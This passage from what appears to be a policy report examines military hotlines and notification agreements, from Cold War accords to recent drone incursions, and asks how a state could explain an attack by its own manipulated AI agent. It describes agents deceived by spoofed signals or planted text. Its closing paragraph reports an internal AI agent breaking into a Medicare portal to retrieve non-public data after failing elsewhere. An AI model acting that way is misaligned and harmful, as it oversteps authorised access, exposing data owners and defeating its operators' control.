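The American account mostly blames the caller, but the coalition was also at fault because it had announced a strike over this line and then let its designated contact be unreachable during the bombing. It is also understandable that an officer would hesitate to give sensitive information to a stranger in a rival's headquarters. Knowing one's counterpart personally helped the American and Soviet navies at their annual meetings, but over Deir ez-Zor it led to deaths because the caller trusted a particular person rather than whoever held the post.

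The line still did some good. Ynet quotes the investigators' view that the outcome would have been worse "had the Russians not called". Coe added, in *Human Error Blamed in Deadly US Strike on Syrian Troops* (2016), that the Russians could call back with the crucial information only because the coalition had already told them about the strike. The simple remedy was for callers to give urgent safety information to whoever answered. Pellerin, in *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*, reports that the command had already changed how it used the line by the time it published its findings. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers avoid much of the problem because any duty officer can receive a written form.

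### Too slow

Karson and Koh write that the Defense Telephone Link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call. That delay makes the line useless to A's watch officer in a crisis, though it may be acceptable for generals discussing next month's exercises. A 2026 memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries may help.

Equipment rarely causes the delay on a hotline that is always open. Johnson received Kosygin's message at 6:15 p.m. on 6 June 1967 and approved an answer at 7:45. The operators sent it at 8:23, and it reached Moscow five minutes later. Earlier that day, Kosygin had taken more than eight hours to answer Johnson. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations had agreed to a simple ceasefire, although Kosygin, in Thompson's view, still wanted Israel to withdraw as well. The Soviet government could not instruct its diplomats as quickly as the leaders exchanged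 messages.

Simon and Simon point out that speed also has a drawback. On 10 June the Soviets told a KGB officer in Washington to find out over lunch how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. The information was meant to inform the leaders' exchange, but they had finished it by the time the lunch took place.

Some weapons leave no time for a call. In October 2016, a few weeks after Deir ez-Zor, a Russian military spokesman warned that air-defence crews in Syria would probably not have time to use the hotline to find out whose missiles were coming or where they were going. An armed boat moves more slowly than a missile, so A and B have a better chance of talking in time. But if A's watch officer has to wait for the head of government to approve every word, the second boat will probably arrive before the message does.

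### Not believed

The Deir ez-Zor warning worked because the coalition believed it. The United States failed to convince Syria or Russia when it sent its regrets through Russia and said the attack had been a mistake. The Syrian government and the Russian ambassador at the United Nations both called the attack deliberate, and the ambassador suggested that the aim had been to wreck a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. Syria declared the ceasefire over two days later.

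The Russians may have believed their accusation or may have found it useful. Either way, the American account was hard for outsiders to check, because it rested on what targeting staff had believed while watching video inside their own headquarters. The full report was classified, and the public got a redacted summary more than two months after the attack.

Johnson had an easier claim to make in June 1967. When Soviet media repeated the Egyptian story about American carrier planes, he told Kosygin over the hotline that it was false and added, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its own ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that the Americans had taken no part, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. American diplomats had already complained through ordinary channels with little effect, so the hotline probably got the complaint taken seriously, but the Soviet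 ships' report settled the matter. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so the Americans went on rebutting the charge for days.

A's message to B would mix claims that B can check with claims that it can't. B's radar can show whether the second boat has turned round, but not whether anyone in A's command gave an order to fire, and B could not observe that somebody had fed the first boat false data.

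The best-known reassuring call to China was in 2020. American defence officials had learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise American attack that October. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to tell his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time". Ruhl recounts the episode as one of the cases where a hotline appears to have helped.

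Most of the problems in the other Chinese cases were absent here. Nobody had died, neither government had a public grievance, and a call scheduled two days ahead would have been soon enough. Milley was also promising that something would not happen, so each day it didn't happen made him more credible. After a strike, delay hurts the caller, because the victims are already dead and each hour without proof makes the claim of manipulation sound more like an excuse.

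Simon and Simon argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that a hotline lets leaders who distrust each other trust each other briefly, provided that they use it privately, keep it exclusive and both regard the situation as a crisis. The Liberty exchange fits this argument well. The exchange on 10 June fits it less well, because Kosygin used the same private line in an acknowledged crisis to threaten war. The third condition may be the hardest for A and B to meet, because A would be calling about a shared emergency while B might think it was simply under attack.

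### What nobody can measure

Most of the record is secret. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, but scholars can readily access only the messages from June 1967. Almost everything we know in detail about how leaders behave on such a line therefore comes from one six-day war, which the American archives cover much more fully than the Soviet ones.

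Secrecy also distorts the comparison between successes and failures. Officials tend to complain when their calls go unanswered, while a call that quietly prevented a clash may stay classified for decades. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in the Biden White House, complained that earlier hotlines to China had rung in empty rooms. But officials who did get through have reason to exaggerate what they achieved. There are also crises in which nobody tried to call. The Washington-Moscow line went unused for more than three weeks before the 1967 war while the situation got steadily worse, and there is no known use of it in 1983, when a NATO exercise called Able Archer alarmed the Soviets.

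Even full access to the archives would not show what would have happened without the call. Governments that get on well enough to set up a hotline and answer it may also be the ones that would have settled a crisis by other means. On 10 June 1967, Moscow grew calmer after Johnson sent calm messages. But Thompson recalled that the televised Security Council session had meanwhile shown Israel accepting a ceasefire, and that Johnson's staff copied this news into his next message. The fighting in Syria was ending as that message went out, so nobody can now separate the message's effect from the effect of the end of the fighting.

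## What have states promised to report about accidents and interference, and how does it work?

Governments can choose whether to use a hotline, but for a few kinds of event, rivals have promised in advance to send a message, so the official who discovers the problem does not have to argue for telling the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union made an early promise of this kind in the Accidents Measures Agreement of 30 September 1971, which aimed to reduce the risk of nuclear war.

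### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons, and to tell the other immediately about certain incidents. According to the summary in *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* (Russia Matters), these include any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" involving a possible nuclear detonation. A fault, a rogue officer and sabotage would all count, and so would an incident whose cause is still unknown, so the government has to report before its investigators have finished. It must also try at once to disarm or destroy the weapon.

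Article 3 comes closest to addressing the problem of a manipulated AI agent. It requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems or their communications. A government must give notice even if it has not traced the interference or identified who caused it, and even if it suspects the state it has to notify.

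The two sides send urgent notices over the hotline. Either may also ask the other about an unexplained nuclear incident, which is useful when a government has detected something unusual but received no notice.

In the patrol boat example, A's watch officer has both triggers by 03:19, an unexplained attack and signs of sensor tampering. But the agreement covers only nuclear weapons and missile warning, so an agreement with the same terms would not require A to notify B.

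The duty also has a loophole, because it applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and the government that would have to report decides whether it could. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system mistakenly detected five missiles coming from the United States. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) credits a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, with the decision not to escalate the alert. Moscow is not known to have told Washington, and the incident became public only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The United States did no better in November 1979, when a training scenario made computers at its air defence headquarters show a massive Soviet attack. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter after the false alarm had reached the newspapers. Once an alarm has proved false, a government can easily persuade itself that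 the risk has passed and that a report would only embarrass it.

### Interference with command networks

The two countries' most senior officers signed a broader military agreement in Moscow on 12 June 1989. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations, 1989) covers four things that forces might do when close to each other in peacetime: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers harmfully, obstructing the other side in an area that both have marked for special caution, and interfering with the other side's command and control networks in a way that could hurt people or damage equipment. Interference means actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the systems that carry signals for controlling forces.

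If a unit detects dangerous interference and believes the other side's forces are causing it, it may inform them. If those forces find that they are, they must quickly stop. An annex lists the radio frequencies to use and gives a set phrase for this situation. The proper response to the phrase is to investigate and, where appropriate, end whatever may be causing the interference. Neither side has to admit responsibility or explain its motives while the danger lasts. Afterwards, the two sides send fuller accounts through their defence attachés, and a joint commission meets at least once a year to consider whether both are keeping to the agreement.

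The rule on straying into foreign territory follows the same sensible order. A crew that crosses the border by mistake should try to make contact, and the other side should care for the crew and help it leave. An agreed statement adds that these procedures apply whether or not the other side knows how the crossing happened, so the crew's safety does not depend on anyone believing its explanation.

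The agreement would be of limited help to A. It makes telling the other side about interference optional, whereas the 1971 agreement made it a duty. The message also goes only to the state suspected of interfering. If A thought that a third state, C, had deceived its boat, the article would give A no reason to contact B, and contacting B under it would in effect accuse B.

The definition of interference also fits jamming much better than deception, because a jammed radio link stops working, while one that carries a false position or a hidden instruction still works. A's lawyers could argue that a forged satellite signal "limits" the boat's navigation system. B's lawyers could reply that the system delivered exactly what it received. The agreement also assumes that the two forces are near each other, but someone who plants text in a shipping database could be on another continent.

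The 1989 agreement would serve A and B better than the 1972 naval one in one respect. It counts the US Coast Guard and the Soviet border troops as armed forces, so a similar agreement could cover B's coastguard ship. *In the Thick of It* (Russia Matters) proposes the 1989 rule on command networks as a model for talks between Washington and Moscow about cyber incidents. The duty to stop interfering is probably the rule's most useful feature for that purpose, because a government can comply quietly while still denying that it interfered.

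### Two offices that are always open

Promises to notify work only if people are on duty to send and receive the notice. In the early 1980s, US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, a former Navy Secretary, proposed centres that would watch around the clock for events that might lead to a nuclear incident. Their working group wanted the centres to help manage crises, deal with nuclear terrorism and host discussions of nuclear doctrine.

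The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 15 September 1987 to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. American negotiators had suggested a wider role for them, including notices of military exercises, but according to CIA reports that Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite, the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only. The centres became a secure channel for messages that other agreements require. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence.

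Diplomats, civil servants and technicians staff the American centre around the clock, according to *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (U.S. State Department, 2012). Its watch officers translate each incoming message immediately and pass it to the agencies concerned. They and their Russian counterparts also test the line every two hours, so an officer with an urgent message at any hour knows that the link worked recently and that someone is at the other end.

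Most messages follow a format that diplomats negotiated beforehand. For example, a 1988 agreement requires at least 24 hours' notice before the launch of a long-range ballistic missile, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile is expected to land. Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, and Zhukov call such notices "in essence preauthorized". A duty officer can send one without asking a minister, because the government gave its permission when it signed the agreement. No such format exists for an attack by a manipulated AI agent.

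The American centre exchanged 1,800 messages with the Soviet Union in its first year. In 2022 it exchanged about 5,000 with all its partners, including about 2,070 notices under New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. The number of New START notices was in line with earlier years, even though Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year. Routine appears to protect a channel better than goodwill does, because officials have to decide to stop a daily exchange but can leave an emergency call unanswered without making any decision.

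Both sides eventually stopped sending notices under New START. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023, the United States kept sending notices unilaterally until June, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Missile launch notices are among those that remain, and Russian officials say they are still committed to them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The line is still open, but it has lost much of the traffic that kept the two staffs in practice.

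China has no such link with the United States. The United States has proposed that the five long-established nuclear powers notify each other of launches and communicate in crises, but they had not agreed as of May 2026. The Congressional Research Service adds that China reportedly gave the United States little warning before testing a missile from a submarine on 6 July 2026. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but did not say whether it would include notification.

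Language would be one small obstacle. A State Department page from 2020, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, lists six working languages, which do not include Chinese. A bill that Representative William Keating introduced in March 2026 would write the centre into law and require Russian and Mandarin linguists at all hours, according to a summary on congress.wiki (2026). Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a bigger obstacle is that the Chinese government is not used to routine messages that senior officials do not constantly oversee. If they are right, a Chinese duty officer might receive a message like A's in seconds and then wait hours for permission to answer it.

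### A message sent, and a message that never arrived

The centres can also carry messages that no treaty requires. On 11 September 2001 the United States put its forces on high alert after the attacks on New York and Washington. Russia could have taken this as preparation for a nuclear strike. The usual military link in the Pentagon was down, so Richard Armitage, the Deputy Secretary of State, sent a short message through the centres announcing the new alert level and adding, "This is not directed at Russia". President Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President Bush that day.

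Armitage's claim was easy to believe because the reason for the alert was on television worldwide. It also concerned a deliberate US action. The episode shows that the staff can handle an unforeseen message quickly, but it gives little evidence of how Moscow would have received an excuse for a strike on Russians.

In January 1995, Norwegian scientists launched a research rocket called Black Brant XII. They had notified the Russian Foreign Ministry beforehand through the established procedure. For reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the Ministry of Defence, so the crews watching Russia's warning radars saw a rocket they could not explain. President Yeltsin put strategic forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that Yeltsin and his top commanders considered for several minutes whether to activate the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. Some specialists doubt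 that Russia came as close to a launch as this account implies, but nobody disputes that the notice failed to reach the radar crews.

Norway had done everything required of it. The failure happened inside the Russian government, where Norway could neither see nor correct it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a notice sent through the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the centre belongs to the Ministry of Defence, but the notice would still have had to reach the radar crews from there.

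This last step would be much harder in the patrol boat case. The Norwegians had given notice before the launch, but A's explanation would have to get from B's capital to the commander at sea before the second boat came within range. A would need some sign that the commander had received it, and an automatic receipt from B's communications office would not show that.

### What a nuclear accident report must contain

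Civilian nuclear power offers the best model for what a report should contain. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (United Nations, 1986). It has 136 parties, including several international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A state must notify others when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and matter for another state's safety.

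Reporting happens in two steps. The state must first notify the countries at risk and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith" of the accident, its nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact place. It must then promptly supply whatever it knows under eight headings:

- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
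- the general characteristics of the release, such as its quantity and chemical form
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release will probably behave over time

The state has to report only the data "then available", but it must add to them at suitable intervals. It can send an assumed cause on the first day and a different, established one a month later without breaking its promise. Most of the headings cover what the neighbours need to know to protect themselves. A neighbour can close its schools without knowing which valve failed. Similarly, B's commander mainly needs to know where A's other boats are and whether A can stop them.

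The convention also lets a state mark information as confidential, which matters if the facts are embarrassing or useful to an enemy. Every party must name a contact point that is available at all hours, and should answer follow-up questions promptly as far as practicable. Disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the United States, the Soviet Union and China opted out of that when they signed.

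The convention's list of facilities and activities ranges from reactors and waste stores to the power sources of satellites, but it omits nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. The five established nuclear powers have declared that they intend to report weapons accidents, but this is voluntary. They would very likely want the same discretion over whether to report incidents involving armed AI agents.

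A recent case illustrates that discretion. On the evening of 3 December 2026, an explosion killed five people at the centre in Sarov where Russia develops its nuclear weapons. The centre announced the same evening that there had been casualties at a non-nuclear production site. The IAEA then asked for details, and Russia replied only late the following evening, according to a Reuters report cited by the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал in *Опровергла внешнее вмешательство* (2026). Russia described experimental work with non-nuclear explosives and told the agency that the event was "entirely unrelated to any external influence or impact", The Insider reports in *Russia tells IAEA that incident which killed five at nuclear center* (2026).

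If no radioactive material escaped, the convention did not require Russia to report anything. Russia still ruled out outside interference about a day after the blast. A large drone attack hit the surrounding region that same night, though no link between the attack and the explosion has been confirmed. Russia's account may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it, and a government at war might rather report an industrial accident than admit that an enemy had reached its weapons laboratory.

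### Cyber incidents, where the culprit is uncertain

Arrangements for reporting cyber attacks come closest to the situation of a state whose AI agent has been tricked, because it can be hard to tell who was responsible. Attackers route cyber attacks through other people's computers, and a government may need months to work out who was behind one. Reactor accidents don't raise this problem, since everybody knows whose reactor it was.

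In June 2013, Presidents Obama and Putin agreed on three communication links between their governments for cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange information about malicious software that appeared to come from the other country's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry urgent questions about serious cyber incidents. The White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council would have a direct telephone line. The links were meant to let one side ask about a suspicious intrusion before treating it as an attack. The agreement did not set out how to establish who was responsible, and it did not require either side to answer truthfully.

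The best-known use of these links was in October 2016, when Obama warned Putin not to use hackers to disrupt the American election, according to Russia Matters. Press reports at the time said the message went through the risk reduction centres about a week before the vote. The US government had by then publicly blamed Russia for stealing and leaking emails, which Russia denied. The link let Washington deliver its accusation privately and in exact words, but it did not settle whether the accusation was true. American officials reported no tampering with the vote count on election day, but nobody outside Moscow can say whether the warning was a reason for that.

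Few cyber messages have followed. The American centre counted 26 sent and received from 2017 to 2022, under both the Russian arrangement and a wider one among members of the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE). It counted almost 12,900 messages under New START in the same period. The wider arrangement was first used in late 2020, when the United States reported the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used software. *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024) still listed cyber incidents among the centre's subjects.

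The number may be small because governments learn about many intrusions by spying, and asking a precise question would reveal what they had seen. Another reason may be that a state loses almost nothing by announcing a missile launch, while sending a cyber notice usually means admitting a weakness or accusing somebody.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that the United States and China would each give timely responses to the other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity. They planned a hotline for problems that arose in handling these requests. Each government would also cooperate in investigating cybercrime from its own territory, as far as its laws allowed, and promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

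A government making such a request is asking the other for help, so it does not have to decide first whether the other is responsible. A could ask B to investigate a signal from B's coast without claiming that B had sent it. But the commitment covered crime and commercial theft, not military operations or ordinary espionage. It also provided no neutral way to decide whether a government had broken it. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking it, which China denied.

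The United Nations opened a worldwide contact directory in May 2024. Each participating state can name a diplomatic and a technical contact for serious cyber incidents, and by 2025 more than a hundred had done so. The UN's disarmament office runs the directory, regularly sends test messages to see who replies, and held a first simulation exercise in 2025. In July 2025, member states agreed that a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, would take over the UN's work on cyber security from 2026, with the directory as one of its tools.

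States don't have to join the directory, and those that do don't have to answer when contacted. The directory lets states find the right office to contact, which helps the many that have no hotline with each other, but it gives nobody the power to investigate.

The UN's most useful contribution on responsibility is its rules for such contacts. In 2021 a group of government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that a state hit by a cyber attack should notify the state it appears to come from. The notice does not in itself imply that the notified state is responsible, and acknowledging it does not mean accepting its contents. These two rules let officials talk before either government has reached a conclusion. Under similar rules, A could tell B that the false radar track seemed to come from B's coast, and B's duty officer could confirm receipt without conceding anything.

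## What did states say when their own weapons, drones or software went astray?

None of these promises covered the missile that India fired into Pakistan by accident on 9 March 2022. It was a BrahMos, a cruise missile that India developed with Russia, and it carried no warhead. A Pakistani military statement, reproduced in Indian Defence Industries' *Accidental Firing of BrahMos* (2022), says air defence operators picked it up over India at 6:43 p.m. and saw it turn suddenly towards Pakistan. According to CASS, a Pakistani think tank, it then flew 124 kilometres into the country at up to three times the speed of sound. It came down at Mian Channu in Punjab, where it damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

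At top speed the missile would have covered those 124 kilometres in under three minutes, so India could hardly have warned Pakistan before it landed. But it could have called straight afterwards to say that nobody had ordered the launch and no more missiles were coming. The two armies had a hotline between their directors of military operations, but India is not known to have used it that night. A 2005 agreement requires both countries to announce ballistic missile tests, but the BrahMos is a cruise missile and this was not a test.

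Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March. India acknowledged it on 11 March, about two days after the launch, saying in a short statement that "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" during routine maintenance. The launch crew must have known at once, so the delay arose higher in the chain of command. The Indian defence ministry expressed deep regret and announced a court of enquiry but offered no evidence. Pakistan summoned the Indian envoy that day. On 12 March it rejected an internal Indian inquiry and demanded a joint one, according to Wikipedia's *2022 India–Pakistan missile incident*, but India held its inquiry alone.

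Pakistan condemned the launch but does not appear to have publicly threatened retaliation, as Gluck notes in *India Accidentally Fires Unarmed Missile into Pakistan* (2022). India's statement cannot explain Pakistan's restraint over the first two days, because Pakistan had not yet received it. But Pakistan's radar had tracked a single missile, which hit neither a military target nor civilians, as Kimball points out in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. The wreckage was on Pakistani soil, where Pakistani experts could check it for signs of a warhead. An accident was already the simplest explanation, and India's statement was consistent with it. State A in the patrol boat example would have a harder time being believed, because its boat has hit a crewed ship and a second boat is on the way.

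### India's explanation changed

On 23 August 2022, five months after India blamed a "technical malfunction", the Indian Air Force announced that three officers had caused the launch by departing from standard procedures, and that it had dismissed them, Janes reports. More detail came out because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The Air Force told the court in March 2024 that a road convoy had been about to move with the missiles' combat connectors still attached to a junction box. The Air Force blamed the convoy commander for failing to have them disconnected, according to The Defence Space's *IAF reveals reasons behind accidental BrahMos combat missile firing into Pakistan*.

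A year earlier, the government had told the same court that the misfire "could have led to a situation of war", as quoted in The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*. It had said nothing so alarming in March 2022, when the defence minister assured parliament that India gave the highest priority to the safety of its weapons.

Sharma calls the Air Force's version misleading and says it conceals material facts, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024). In his petition, he says others ignored and overrode safety warnings on the launcher's screen. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, has used that passage to question whether the launch was an accident. Neither settles the matter, because Sharma is fighting for his career and has reasons to blame others, and Kazmi, as an analyst in Islamabad, has reasons to believe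 him. But India made the suspicion easier to sustain by naming a cause on the same day it ordered an inquiry into it. India could have said that the launch was unintended and the cause unknown, and nothing that came out later would have contradicted that statement.

### Drones that jamming pushed off course

The nearest precedents for an adversary-induced action are drones that electronic warfare has pushed into a country their owner did not mean to attack. Ukraine has repeatedly sent drones against Russian ports near St Petersburg in 2026, and Russia tries to stop them partly by jamming satellite navigation signals and imitating them (spoofing). Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026) counts nine incidents in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 2025 and at least 15 in 2026 by 21 May. Attack drones typically follow a programmed route to set coordinates,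 so their owners, unlike A, do not have to explain why the machine chose a target.

Two drones crashed in south-eastern Finland on 29 March 2026. The Finnish president said that day that one was Ukrainian and that Finland faced no military threat. By the next day, Ukraine had apologised. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, said that Ukraine had not directed any drones towards Finland and that "the most likely cause" was Russian electronic warfare, as Inayatullah reported in *Finnish police say stray Ukrainian drone carried warhead* (2026). Tykhyi added that Ukraine had already given Finland all the information needed to clarify what had happened, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine names likely cause of drones crash in Finland* (2026).

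On 9 September, Finnish police and border guards published their findings on four drones found in March and April, all of which had carried explosives. They concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, and that Ukraine had not aimed them at Finland. The prosecutor saw no grounds for criminal charges and closed the case, Lehto reports in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (2026).

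The inquiry confirmed Ukraine's explanation, but this took more than five months, even though the two governments were on good terms and Finland had the wreckage. Because Ukraine had said "most likely", it would have had to correct only a guess if the inquiry had blamed a bad route or a broken receiver instead, whereas India had to replace something it had stated as fact.

The jamming did not excuse Ukraine for long. Two more drones entered Finland on 3 May, during an attack on the port of Primorsk, about 50 kilometres from the Finnish border. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, blamed negligence and said that Ukraine must plan its operations to minimise the risk from Russian interference, according to European Pravda's *Finnish defence minister condemns Ukrainian drones entering Finnish airspace* (2026). By then, Russia's jamming in the area was well known. A could probably claim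 manipulation once, but after that B would ask why A was still sending out boats that somebody could deceive.

### A warning before the drones arrived

Twelve days later Ukraine apparently gave the kind of timely warning that A would need to give. Sources told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that Ukraine had warned Finland overnight that it had mistakenly sent armed drones towards the country, according to European Pravda's *Media* (2026). The drones' route may have been programmed wrongly. The Finnish interior ministry told the 1.8 million people of the Helsinki region to take shelter, and Helsinki airport stopped flights for three hours. No drones arrived, perhaps because Russian air defences shot them down on the way.

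Neither government has confirmed where the warning came from. A Finnish general said only that the armed forces had "several different methods and channels" (Arab News, *No drones detected in Finnish airspace, after drone alert*). If the newspaper is right, Ukraine told Finland about its own mistake within hours, before it knew whether anyone would be hurt, and did not blame Russia. Ukraine may have found this easier because it needs Finland's support and had no reason to fear that Finland would shoot back.

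On 31 March Lithuania's deputy defence minister, Tomas Godliauskas, asked Ukraine to tell the Baltic states whenever it knew that it had lost a drone near them. Latvia's defence minister, Andris Sprūds, was more doubtful. He said that flight paths are operational information and that Ukraine has to decide whether to share them, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Offers Battle-Tested Drone Experts to NATO's Baltic Frontier After Airspace Breaches*. A notice giving only where and when Ukraine lost contact with a drone would reveal much less than its full route, and would still help a neighbour know where to look.

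### Three days of silence in Latvia

Early on 7 May, three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia. Two crashed, one of them into empty fuel tanks in the city of Rezekne. The Latvian defence ministry immediately held Russia responsible, because Russian electronic warfare can divert Ukrainian drones, but said it could not yet confirm whose drones they were. Latvian officials reportedly already had evidence of where the drones came from, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How a Ukrainian air assault on Russia led to the resignation*. Ukraine acknowledged on 10 May that the drones were its own.

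Potapkin argues in *Ukrainian drones crashing in Latvia trigger a government crisis* (2026) that many Latvians took the silence of nearly three days as reluctance to admit something politically awkward. The defence minister resigned on 10 May, and the prime minister announced her own resignation four days later. The silence was only part of the reason for the resignations. The armed forces' sensors had also missed the first drone, the public alerts had come too late, and the governing parties had been quarrelling for months about an airline and a railway.

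Even so, the affair shows that a government receiving an explanation must quickly tell its own public something, a need that the Cold War agreements mostly ignored. B's leaders will face questions about the damaged coastguard ship by morning. If A has given them nothing they can repeat, they will probably say what their voters already suspect, which will be hard to take back.

### What Ukraine's friends would not confirm

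Kyiv blamed Russian interference for sending its drones astray and claimed that Russia had done this on purpose. In March the Ukrainian foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said Ukraine had intelligence that Russia was deliberately diverting drones towards Finland and the Baltic states, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine has intel Russia sending drones toward Baltic states and Finland*. After Rezekne he said investigations had proved it. When a Romanian F-16 on NATO duty shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia on 19 May, Ukraine apologised again, and Tykhyi wrote that "Moscow does this on purpose".

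Other governments could confirm only part of this. Estonia reported heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time of the shooting-down, according to The Aviationist's *Romanian F-16s Shoot Down Rogue Drone in Estonian Airspace* (2026). But Russia has an obvious reason to jam signals around its ports when drones are attacking them, and some of those drones will then drift across a border whether or not Russia intends it. The Finnish findings in September mention jamming and weather but not deliberate steering. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, had said in late May that he did not believe Russia was trying to send drones to Finland, based on information from the Finnish armed forces.

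Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, warned that Russia could take control of Ukrainian drones and send them into NATO countries, but Kyiv has not published intelligence showing that this has happened.

Russia, meanwhile, accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace for its attacks, and treated the stray drones that had landed there as evidence. The Baltic states denied the accusation in a joint statement. If A says that somebody deceived its boat, whoever did it will also give their own account of what happened.

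Finland could accept that jamming had moved the drones without deciding what Russia had intended. Similarly, B could accept that A's boat had the wrong position. But if A adds that somebody did this to start a war, B also has to judge a motive.

### Poland used the warning and rejected the explanation

Poland heard a similar explanation from the other side after drones entered its airspace 19 times on the night of 9–10 September 2025, during a Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Some of the drones had come through Belarus, a Russian ally. Relations between Poland and Belarus were so bad that Poland had decided a day earlier to close their whole border.

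Between 11 p.m. and 4 a.m., Belarusian duty officers told their Polish and Lithuanian counterparts over existing military channels that unidentified aircraft were approaching. Pavel Muraveiko, chief of the Belarusian general staff, described the exchange the next day in a statement carried in Beshenkovichi District Executive Committee's *Belarus notifies Poland, Lithuania about incoming drones this night* (2025). He said that Russian and Ukrainian jamming had pushed the drones off course and that Belarus had shot some of them down.

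General Wiesław Kukuła, the head of Poland's armed forces, confirmed the warning. He told a television channel, "We did not reject it", and said Poland had sent back data on objects flying towards Belarus, according to Polskie Radio's *Army chief says Belarus warned Poland of incoming drones during Russian airstrike* (2025). He also called the warning helpful, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Belarus and Poland Share Military Information Despite Worsening Political Relations*.

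Polish Foreign Minister Radosław Sikorski said the same day that Polish and NATO air forces had concluded that the drones "did not veer off course, but were deliberately targeted". Poland asked for formal consultations with its NATO allies, and two days later the alliance announced a new operation to strengthen its eastern flank. When President Trump suggested that the incursion might have been a mistake, Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly said it was not, according to The New Arab's *Polish PM Tusk contradicts Trump, says Russian drone incursions not a mistake*.

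Duty officers could accept the warning while ministers rejected the explanation, because only the warning could be checked. A Polish radar operator could look where the Belarusians said to look and see within minutes whether anything was there, and scrambling aircraft for nothing would have done little harm. But nobody in Poland could look up what a Russian officer had programmed into a drone the day before. This is fairly good news for A, because B's commander could use the second boat's position and heading straight away, even while B's government was calling A a liar.

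Russia's statement gave Poland little reason to change its mind. The defence ministry said that it had planned no strikes on targets in Poland and offered consultations. It also cast doubt on whether its drones had been there, saying that those which had "supposedly crossed" the border had a range of no more than 700 kilometres, according to European Pravda's *Moscow comments on appearance of Russian drones over Poland* (2025). Ukraine, by contrast, had said that the drone in Finland was its own, apologised, and handed over information.

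The two cases differed in too many other ways to show that candour made the difference. Poland counted 19 incursions in one night, while Finland had to account for two crashes. Finland had also detected the jamming with its own equipment. Above all, Finland wanted Ukraine to win its war, and Poland regarded Russia as a threat, so Kyiv would probably have got a friendlier hearing even with a worse explanation. Nobody outside Moscow knows for certain whether the drones over Poland were there on purpose. Between A and B, the state hearing the explanation would already see the other as a threat, as Poland saw Russia and Syria saw the United States after Deir ez-Zor.

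### When a company knows first

A government might notice when one of its own missiles or drones goes missing, but it may have no chance of noticing when a company's software goes astray. Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Someone had asked it to research medical spending, and it had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. No account suggests that an outsider had manipulated the agent.

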